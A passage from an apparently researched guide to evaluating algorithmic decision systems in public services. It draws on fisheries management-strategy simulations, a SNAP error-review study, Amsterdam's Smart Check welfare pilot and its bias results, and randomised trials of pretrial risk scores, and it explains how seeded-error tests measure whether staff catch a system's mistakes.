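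Analysts usually test each rule in several rival models and choose one that performs acceptably in all or most of them. ICCAT (2023), the commission that sets quotas for Atlantic tuna, did this for bluefin, testing each candidate rule on 48 models with 48 runs of 30 years in each, or 2,304 runs in all. Its requirements included at least a 60% chance that each stock would be healthy and free of overfishing at the end, and at most a 15% chance that it would fall below a danger limit between years 11 and 30. The second requirement excluded the first ten years because some models started with depleted stocks, which needed time to recover.

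Pooling the runs can hide a failure. If a rule always let the stock fall below the danger limit in 7 of 48 equally weighted models and never in the other 41, its overall risk would be 14.6%, just under a maximum of 15%. But if one of those seven models is the true one, the stock is certain to fall below the limit. Testers should also report the result for the model where the rule performs worst and explain what makes that model different.

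The number of models can also be misleading, because two models that disagree about how a fish stock works may reveal more than a thousand that share the same assumptions. Mackinson and colleagues' 1,000 versions of the North Sea were one ecosystem model with different numbers in it. None let the climate change after 2013, so even 10,000 versions would not have tested the effect of warming. NAFO, which manages fisheries in the north-west Atlantic, tested its rule for Greenland halibut on two differently built models of the stock.

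Comparisons between rules are usually safer than predictions. If every model understates the effect of warming, all the stock forecasts will be too high, but the same rule may well still protect the stocks best. The 40-10 rule, for example, kept its advantage over the other methods when Benson and colleagues changed the quality of the assessment, the mix of boats and the starting stock.

### When to suspend a tested rule

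Fisheries bodies also specify in advance what would show that conditions at sea have moved outside the range they simulated, in what they call an *exceptional circumstances* protocol. These are the main triggers in ICCAT's protocol and in NAFO's, which appears in its *Recommendations from the WG-RBMS addressed to the Commission* (2018).

| What has gone wrong | ICCAT, bluefin tuna | NAFO, Greenland halibut |
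|---|---|---|
| The stock is outside the simulated range | A combined survey index is outside the middle 95% of simulated values | The combined index is outside the middle 90% |
| Data are missing | At least three of ten indices in one year, or at least two for two years running | In five years, more than one value from a major survey or more than two from a minor one |
| People are not following the rule | The catch is at least 20% above the quota | Officials set a quota that did not come from the rule |

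At ICCAT, a trigger leads to an investigation rather than an automatic suspension. This makes sense because false alarms are inevitable. Even if the models are right, an index will fall outside the middle 95% of its range in about one year in 20. ICCAT checks two indices, one for each side of the Atlantic, so if they vary independently, it should expect a false alarm about once a decade.

If the scientists find that a stock is declining enough to need action, the member governments have to agree on a response. If they cannot, ICCAT's protocol cuts the quota for the affected area by 10% for the following year. Without this default, governments that wanted no cut could get their way by prolonging the argument. A public body could adopt a similar default for its own software, such as halving the number of automated referrals until managers agree on a remedy.

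Scientists at NAFO lacked the data they needed to apply an earlier version of the halibut protocol. They were supposed to compare the actual catch with the simulated range, which for 2012 was 15,794 to 18,100 tonnes in one group of models. But they had no catch estimates for 2011 or 2012, so they could not say whether circumstances were exceptional. A year later, NAFO still had no estimates for those years, or for 2013. The simulation had assumed that boats would catch exactly their quota, and without catch estimates the scientists could not check that assumption either.

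The 2018 protocol is better in both respects. It treats missing survey data as a trigger and reports that the newer simulation included catches 10% over the quota. When surveys were missing again, Regular, Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022) found that leaving out similar data from past years made little difference to the quota. They then tried a range of values, from pessimistic to optimistic, for one of the missing surveys.

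Adding rival models makes these alarms less sensitive. More varied simulated futures widen the range that counts as normal, so the real stock can decline further before anyone has to investigate. A faulty survey may not set off an alarm at all. In the 40-10 example, the estimated stock rises smoothly and settles at about 39,500 tonnes, which looks like a successful recovery. Some checks should therefore use data the rule does not depend on.

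### Reviewing food benefits before payment

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies part of this approach to SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states in which payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. Experienced staff can reduce errors by checking cases before payment, but they do not have time to check every case.

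The study uses federal audit records from 2024, which list each error and its cause, to simulate three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest. In the second, a language model reads the case files and flags specific discrepancies. In the third, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

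No such language model was tested, so its performance is an assumption. Chohlas-Wood assumes that it flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and that 80% of its flags are correct. The model cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. A reviewer takes five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

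Under these assumptions, the combined method brings errors below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions where they were excessive. Risk ranking alone does so in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeed, risk ranking typically takes about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood then made the AI and the reviewers worse, one at a time. The table shows how many jurisdictions got below 6%. The percentages follow from the assumptions when a case has one visible error and no false flags, and staff have time to review everything.

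| | AI flags alone: jurisdictions | Errors corrected | Combined method: jurisdictions | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 64% | 26 | 74% |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 48% | 25 | 68% |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 48% | 24 | 58% |
| Both | Not simulated | 36% | Not simulated | 56% |

With AI flags alone, a weak AI and weak reviewers do equal damage, since 0.6 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.6. With the combined method, weak reviewers do more damage, because nobody looks at a case again after a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, whereas staff doing an ordinary search may still find an error that the AI missed. A state could reduce this risk by having a second person recheck a sample of dismissed flags.

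The results are more sensitive to the assumption about which errors leave a trace in the documents. Depending on that assumption, AI flags alone are enough for as few as 14 jurisdictions or for all 27. The study never varies the share of flags that are right. If that share were 50% instead of 80%, reviewers would spend 10 minutes instead of 6.25 on flags for each real error, and applicants might face more needless requests for documents.

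The simulation has no feedback, which is the main thing MSE adds. Its caseworkers and applicants behave the same way however the state checks cases. But caseworkers who expect a second check may take less care. Suppose a state has a 10% error rate and its reviews remove half the errors, leaving 5%. If less careful work raises the rate before review to 13%, the reviews leave 6.5% and the state has to pay. Applicants may also give up when staff ask for more documents. The audits sample only households that receive benefits, so a state's error rate could fall while fewer eligible people get help.

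A fuller simulation would let both groups respond and run for several years, but someone would first have to measure how strongly they respond. Until then, a state could borrow the idea of an exceptional circumstances protocol. For example, the study covers reviewers who correct 60% to 100% of flagged errors, so a state that finds its reviewers correct only 45% should stop relying on the projected savings. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing the AI's flags with human assessments of real case files, then running pilots that also measure delays, the burden on applicants and whether people receive the right amount.

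## Trying the system in the live service

A simulation relies on assumptions about how staff and applicants will behave, and an agency can check those assumptions only in the live service. It can introduce the system there in four stages, each exposing more people to the system's mistakes than the last.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The system scores real cases, but staff do not see the output | How many cases it flags, and where it disagrees with staff | How staff and applicants react to it |
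| Limited pilot | Some staff use it for a fixed period | Workload, delays, complaints | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases get its advice | How much the advice changes decisions and outcomes | Whether the effect would hold elsewhere |
| Staged expansion | Offices join a few at a time | Problems that come with scale | Harm that takes years to appear |

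In a shadow run, the agency compares the system's output with the decisions staff made without it. Someone then has to find out which was right where the two differ, and also check a sample of cases where they match, because both may be wrong.

A pilot needs *stopping rules*, set in advance, that state which results will end it and who gives the order. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department's permanent secretary said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. A stopping rule would put a number on "as expected". The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so the department could end the trial if the model's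 first 500 reviews find errors at no higher a rate.

A pilot also needs an end date. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) warn of algorithms that run for years as "pilots" while becoming an important part of daily work. Their paper, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, is advice on welfare checks from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there are few independent evaluations of government systems in live use. Amsterdam's Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and summaries of the results.

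### Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

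Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that the label the model was trained to predict, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

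The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
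| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows a bias against Dutch citizens, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications have problems, no realistic model can treat them equally on all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

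The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with problems and more to those without, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew. A gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants, also grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

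### The pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time its results had consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as the start. Investigations increased, though the model was meant to reduce them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project.

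The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that wrong flags decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The city may be right about bias, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a rate 22% higher, 98 women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would be under 4%. The reversal may therefore be real or partly due to chance.

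It is harder to tell whether the model outperformed the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current results to compare it with. But according to the Pulitzer Center story, on which Lighthouse also worked, a human reviewed the same applications. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register may explain the difference. It describes an employee checking each flag before anyone investigated, knowing that the model had raised it. This safeguard cannot show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model. Comparing the pilot with earlier years is a poor substitute because the applicants may have changed.

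The figures have other weaknesses. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. When it reran parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though Lighthouse considers them substantively the same.

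### The base-rate trap

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low for the live service. Investigators had found that over half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. When problem cases become this much rarer, a model can flag too many applicants even if it still tells problem cases from sound ones just as well.

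Take an invented model that flags 70% of applications with a problem and 30% of sound ones.

| Out of 1,000 applications | If half have a problem | If 7% have a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 15% |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any application has a problem, multiplied by 70/30. The odds of a problem are 1 to 1 in the first column and 7 to 93 in the second. At the 7% base rate, a model that still caught 70% of problems would have to wrongly flag only about 5% of sound applications for half of its flags to be right.

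Lighthouse Reports believes the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold. But the model would then have missed more problems, and the bias might have remained.

An agency can detect this trap without investigating anyone. The invented model would flag about 66 of the first 200 applications, while caseworkers who flag 7% would flag 14. A shadow run on all incoming applications would show the difference within days. Tests on past cases may not show it if most of those cases were suspicious to begin with. The rates in the first table above imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had a problem, which is much closer to the share in the training data than to the 7%.

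Smart Check seems to have done better than the invented model. *Amsterdam gestopt met AI-pilot voor bijstandsaanvragen*, from the Dutch local government news site Gemeente.nu, reports that half of Smart Check's flags were right. One possible reason is that 7% is only the share of applications that caseworkers flagged. The share with a problem is unknown and could be higher.

### What nobody investigated

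If neither the model nor a caseworker flags an application, nobody looks for a problem, and the records show it as sound. A pilot can therefore measure how many flags are right, but not how many problems the system misses. A model that flagged only the ten most blatant cases a year would score very well on the first measure, even if it missed many others. Retraining on these records makes the gaps worse, as in the example of the two districts, where the model sent ever more checks to the district that already had most of them.

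The remedy is to investigate a small random sample of the applications that nobody flagged. El Aazani and colleagues recommend combining algorithmic selection with random samples and selection by experts, to avoid tunnel vision and feedback loops.

Suppose the invented model screens 10,000 applications, of which 7% have a problem. It leaves 6,720 unflagged, including 210 with a problem. Investigating a random sample of 400 unflagged applications would turn up about a dozen problems. The office could then estimate that the model catches between roughly 60% and 84% of all problems, which is imprecise but much better than no estimate.

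The drawback is that the office investigates about 388 people with sound applications in order to learn from the results. El Aazani and colleagues describe being selected as intrusive and stressful when the checks are strict. But the model already selects 2,790 people with sound applications for investigation, and the office cannot sensibly reduce that number without knowing what it would miss.

The office can make the checks easier on the sampled applicants by continuing payments, avoiding home visits and explaining afterwards that they were chosen at random. El Aazani and colleagues also suggest a small payment or other reward for people who cooperate with a check. Investigators should not know which cases were chosen at random, or they may investigate them less thoroughly.

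### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Courts have the same problem in reverse. A judge who releases someone before trial will find out whether they come back, but if the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have come back without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and a randomised trial can partly solve it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation to the judge for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires only a signed promise to return.

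A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, and the people arrested did not know which group they were in. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The early results cover 1,891 people whose first hearing was in the first 12 months.

Judges gave signature bonds to 74.8% of people when deciding without the PSA and 74.4% when deciding with it. The researchers found little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what those people did afterwards.

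The PSA may also have made judges more lenient towards women. In the raw counts, cash bail for non-white women fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73, while for white women it stayed at about 21%. Because there were so few cases and several groups to compare, this result needs to be checked in the full data before anyone acts on it.

To see whether the PSA made decisions more accurate, we need to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demand cash from someone who would have returned without it. We can observe only the first kind directly, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomized trial can still reveal whether the second became more common. Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same share of people who would return on a signature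 bond. If a smaller share of one group got a signature bond and returned, a larger share of that group must have faced cash bail needlessly.

The early counts give this result:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court (visible mistakes) | 218 of 943 (23.1%) | 221 of 948 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, returned | 487 of 943 (51.6%) | 484 of 948 (51.1%) |

Visible mistakes rose by 0.2 percentage points and hidden ones by about 0.6, so judges did about 0.8 points worse with the PSA. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect, or with a moderate improvement or decline. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 25,000 cases. A public body planning a trial should first calculate how many cases it needs, because a trial that finds "no effect" may have been too small to detect one.

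Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA did not make judges more accurate. Judges did not ignore it, since they disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. Following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions than judges made with or without it, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

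One weakness of this design is that the same judges handled both groups. A judge who sees the PSA in every other case may start to reason the same way in the others, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates different judges deciding the Dane County cases to see how biases in their responses could distort the estimated effect. An agency could avoid some of this distortion by randomly assigning whole offices, but it would need many offices.

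A similar trial in four Utah counties shows why one site is not enough. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests there. When the PSA and the judges disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher in Dane County, but the judges were harsher in Utah. Utah's judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they were not shown it, and in 46.1% when they were. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning them into recommendations. Utah's judges also decided from paper files, without a hearing.

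### Expanding in stages

When HMRC scaled up its travel match, it changed the staff, the letter and the search period at once. An agency that changes one thing at a time is much more likely to find out which change caused a problem. If it also randomly chooses the order in which offices join, the offices still waiting provide a comparison like the one Amsterdam lost.

Some effects appear only at full scale. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers is testing GeoMatch, an algorithm that assigns refugees to the municipalities where they are most likely to find work. A pilot that sends 50 refugees to a city with plenty of jobs may help them and barely affect anyone else. But if the agency places everyone this way, each refugee sent to that city takes a place that another could have had. Researchers quoted in Gemeente.nu's *Algoritme vergroot ongelijkheid onder statushouders* say GeoMatch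 already gives the good places to refugees with slightly better prospects and sends the rest where their chances are poor. An evaluation that counts only the refugees GeoMatch placed well would miss this.

The agency wants to use GeoMatch on a large scale, although one of its internal reports warns of a high risk of discrimination. The researchers want the experiment paused until outsiders can check how the system works.

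### Testing on people who cannot refuse

Someone who needs welfare to pay the rent cannot realistically refuse if applying means taking part in a test of the system. Letting people opt out would also weaken the test, because the people who opted out would probably differ from the rest.

In Amsterdam, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, represented applicants. The city removed age and some other inputs at its request. But in March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and did not tell the elected city council about the pilot until the month it had planned to start it.

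The best argument for the live trial is that applicants cannot refuse the old process either, and the caseworkers had biases too. If an agency is going to introduce a system, testing it on 1,600 people is better than using it untested on everyone. Whether it should introduce the system at all is a separate question. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging citizens' future behaviour by data about the past, which a more accurate system would still do.

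A reasonable condition, whatever the law requires, is that the test leaves nobody worse off than the old process would. Amsterdam could have had caseworkers and Smart Check screen every application separately. Investigators would have used their full powers only on applications the caseworkers flagged, and checked the model's additional flags on paper, without consequences. The city could still have compared the model with the caseworkers. This design would have saved no work during the test. It also could not have shown how staff respond to the model's advice, but the city could have tested that with seeded errors.

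Harvard's ethics board approved the Dane County trial, and judges remained free to ignore the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). But the people arrested had no say in whether they took part, and telling them which group they were in could have affected the results.

### A failed system or a successful test?

Smart Check did not achieve what the city wanted, and the city accepted the results and stopped it after a few months. Earlier Dutch systems for detecting benefit fraud did far more damage before anyone intervened. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the model deserved perhaps another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm.

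The test mostly worked as a way of protecting the public, but it was much weaker as a measurement. The city cannot show whether the model was better or worse than its caseworkers. A shadow run could have revealed the excess of flags before any applicant faced an investigation. The register entry, last edited by the city in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

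The criterion for success was also impossible to meet. According to Gemeente.nu, the model had to show no bias in live use. A test of 1,600 applications cannot prove the absence of bias, and the caseworkers would have failed the same criterion. If the city had kept the comparison, it could have tested whether the model was no more biased than the caseworkers, within a stated margin.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping it, the city also chose to return to the old process. The city's analysis had found that process biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

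## Testing whether staff catch the system's errors

The employee who checked Smart Check's flags in Amsterdam could protect applicants only by noticing when the system was wrong. A tester can measure how often staff notice errors by planting some among the system's recommendations.

### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system more than it deserves. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission when they follow the software's advice to refuse a benefit, even though a payslip in the file shows that the applicant qualifies. The caseworker in the first Avola scenario, by de Troya and colleagues, makes this kind of error. A flood forecaster makes an error of omission when they overlook a rising river because no alarm sounded.

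The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

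A test has to measure both how often staff accept wrong advice (automation bias) and how often they reject good advice (algorithm aversion), because a reviewer could get a perfect score on either measure alone by rejecting or approving everything. Which tendency will dominate is hard to predict. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observed that researchers had mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and aversion in predictions about the future. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that, among the studies it reviewed, most of those that found automation bias had asked people to make predictions.

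### Planting the errors

The best source of realistic errors is the system's own history, including successful appeals, complaints and cases the model got wrong in earlier tests. An office using a tool like Avola could feed it a two-year-old address or last year's income limit. Some errors should favour the applicant and others harm them, since staff may look harder for one kind.

The file must also contain the evidence a careful reviewer would need to spot the error. If the only proof is in a payroll database that caseworkers cannot open, the test will show that review cannot stop that error. That finding is useful, but it does not measure how alert the caseworkers are, so the tester should report such cases separately.

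Planted errors must never affect a real person. The safest method is to use closed cases in a training copy of the software, but staff who know that nothing depends on their decisions may work differently. The alternative is to put invented applicants into the live queue and block any letter or payment in their names. Someone outside the team keeps a list of the planted cases, checks every evening that none has had an effect outside the test, and can end the test. Even with these safeguards, using the live queue would be wrong for a child-protection hotline, because an invented referral could take a worker away from a real child.

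Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which cases it has planted. The errors should also be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a third of the advice in a test is wrong, staff will probably become wary and catch more errors than they usually would. But rare errors make the test longer. To include 60 errors, a tester needs 1,200 cases if one in 20 is wrong, and 6,000 if one in 100 is.

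The tester should also vary working conditions, because earlier studies link over-reliance to time pressure and complicated tasks. They should randomly assign each error to an ordinary day or to a surge, with twice the cases or half the time. Otherwise, staff may miss more errors during the surge only because those errors were harder to spot. A second group of staff should decide the same cases without seeing any recommendation, because a case that they also get wrong may just be difficult.

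Ordinary records cannot replace tests with seeded errors, in which the tester knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is hard to prove in practice, partly because nobody knows the right answer for many of the decisions that people oversee.

### What the override rate hides

In an invented test, staff review 1,200 recommendations, of which 60 carry seeded errors.

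| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accept the advice | 1,026 | 27 | 1,053 |
| Staff override it | 114 | 33 | 147 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

Staff caught 33 of the 60 errors, or 55%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be about 42% to 68%. The range is wider if only a few reviewers took part, because one careless person can miss several errors. Staff also overrode 114 of the 1,140 correct recommendations, or 10%.

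Altogether, staff overrode 147 recommendations, about 12%. A manager might find this reassuring, since staff are not approving everything. Some official guidance encourages that view. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that European and British data-protection bodies warn that a decision may count as fully automated if staff agree with the system too often.

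But only 33 of the 147 overrides, or 22%, were right. Staff who overrode 147 recommendations at random would have caught about 7 errors. More skilful staff might have caught 57 errors and overridden 90 correct recommendations. The override rate would be 12% in all three cases.

Review also raised the number of wrong decisions from 60 to 141, made up of the 27 errors that staff missed and the 114 correct recommendations that they overrode. Review is still worthwhile if a missed error does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a needless override (114 needless overrides / 33 errors caught). That is plausible if an override means telephoning the applicant, but less so if it means refusing them a benefit.

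The balance between caught errors and needless overrides is worse when errors are rarer. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases and staff behave the same way, they will catch about 7 errors in 1,200 cases and override about 119 correct recommendations. A missed error would then have to be about 18 times as harmful as a needless override for staff review to break even.

An experienced colleague should recheck the 114 cases before anyone abolishes the review on this evidence, because the system also makes errors that nobody planted, and some of these overrides may have corrected them.

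The second group, working without recommendations, helps to explain the 27 misses. If that group got 12 of the 60 seeded cases wrong, the bad advice probably accounts for about 15 of the 27. The other 12 would call for better training or clearer files, whatever the office does about the software.

Comparing how well staff catch errors under different conditions requires more test errors. Suppose staff caught 20 of 30 on ordinary days and 13 of 30 during a surge. This fall from 67% to 43% could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 24 points either way. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall of this size, the tester would need about 70 errors in each condition.

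### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County began showing the Family Screening Tool's scores to its hotline workers, who decide which reports to investigate. Faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how workers responded to the wrong scores. They point out that it would have been unethical to create these conditions for a randomised field trial.

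Researchers compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 referrals that workers were free to accept or reject. Workers clearly used the tool. Among cases that the recalculated scores put in the highest-risk group, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterwards.

However, workers did not follow the score blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

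Workers were worse at overriding scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. The difference is fairly small, but most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the wrongly labelled families may have been near the threshold.

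The recalculated score is also only the tool's estimate, and a worker could have good reasons to depart from it. Workers also had the telephone call and the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Workers may also have corrected individual cases without recognising the fault. The screen showed a score without the figures behind it, and the researchers think workers might have discovered the problem if they had seen them.

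More recent field evidence is encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave child-protection workers an algorithm's advice while they decided what to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced both maltreatment-related hospital admissions and the surveillance of Black children. Workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions. In the study's simulations, workers using the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone. However, the trial measured the effect of having the tool and did not measure how often staff notice its errors.

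### Cadets and law students

Two experiments published in 2026 come closer to a seeded-error test. In one, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide from three features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

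In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer about half as often as the public: 3.9% of the time (20 of 516 rounds), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These appear to be shares of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

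The study's figures for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, are less useful. Both groups reportedly did this in about 45% of rounds, but that figure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those who were right from the start. A tester should count only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

The researchers think that military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became more familiar in between. The cadets were also better at the task: in practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for this difference. The AI was wrong about half the time, which no agency would tolerate in a real system.

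Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser in the instructions as extensively tested and trained. A tester should therefore describe the system to staff the way their managers normally do.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used real court files in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet certain requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen of these requirements. The researchers examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

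They then built an assistant that uses a language model to judge each requirement and links its answer to the relevant passage in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students, some of them randomly assigned to use the assistant, reviewed 12 cases each. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, students who had it made 62% fewer mistakes about the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt.

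The study measured both wrongful rejections and missed defects. On the most serious defects, students wrongly rejected about 18% of sound cases without the assistant and 9% with it. They caught 11 of 18 inconsistent claims without it and 17 with it. But for defects in the debtor's address, they caught 13 of 19 without it and 12 with it. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes but accepted a few wrong answers on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

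These counts are too small to show how often staff would miss the assistant's worst errors. The students were also new to the task, had up to ten minutes per case instead of the court's four, and used the assistant in a single session. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

### Does a rule requiring a human do harm?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot oversee them reliably, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then rely on the same staff to correct it.

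In his view, the rules therefore do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who chose the tools to the staff who use them. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

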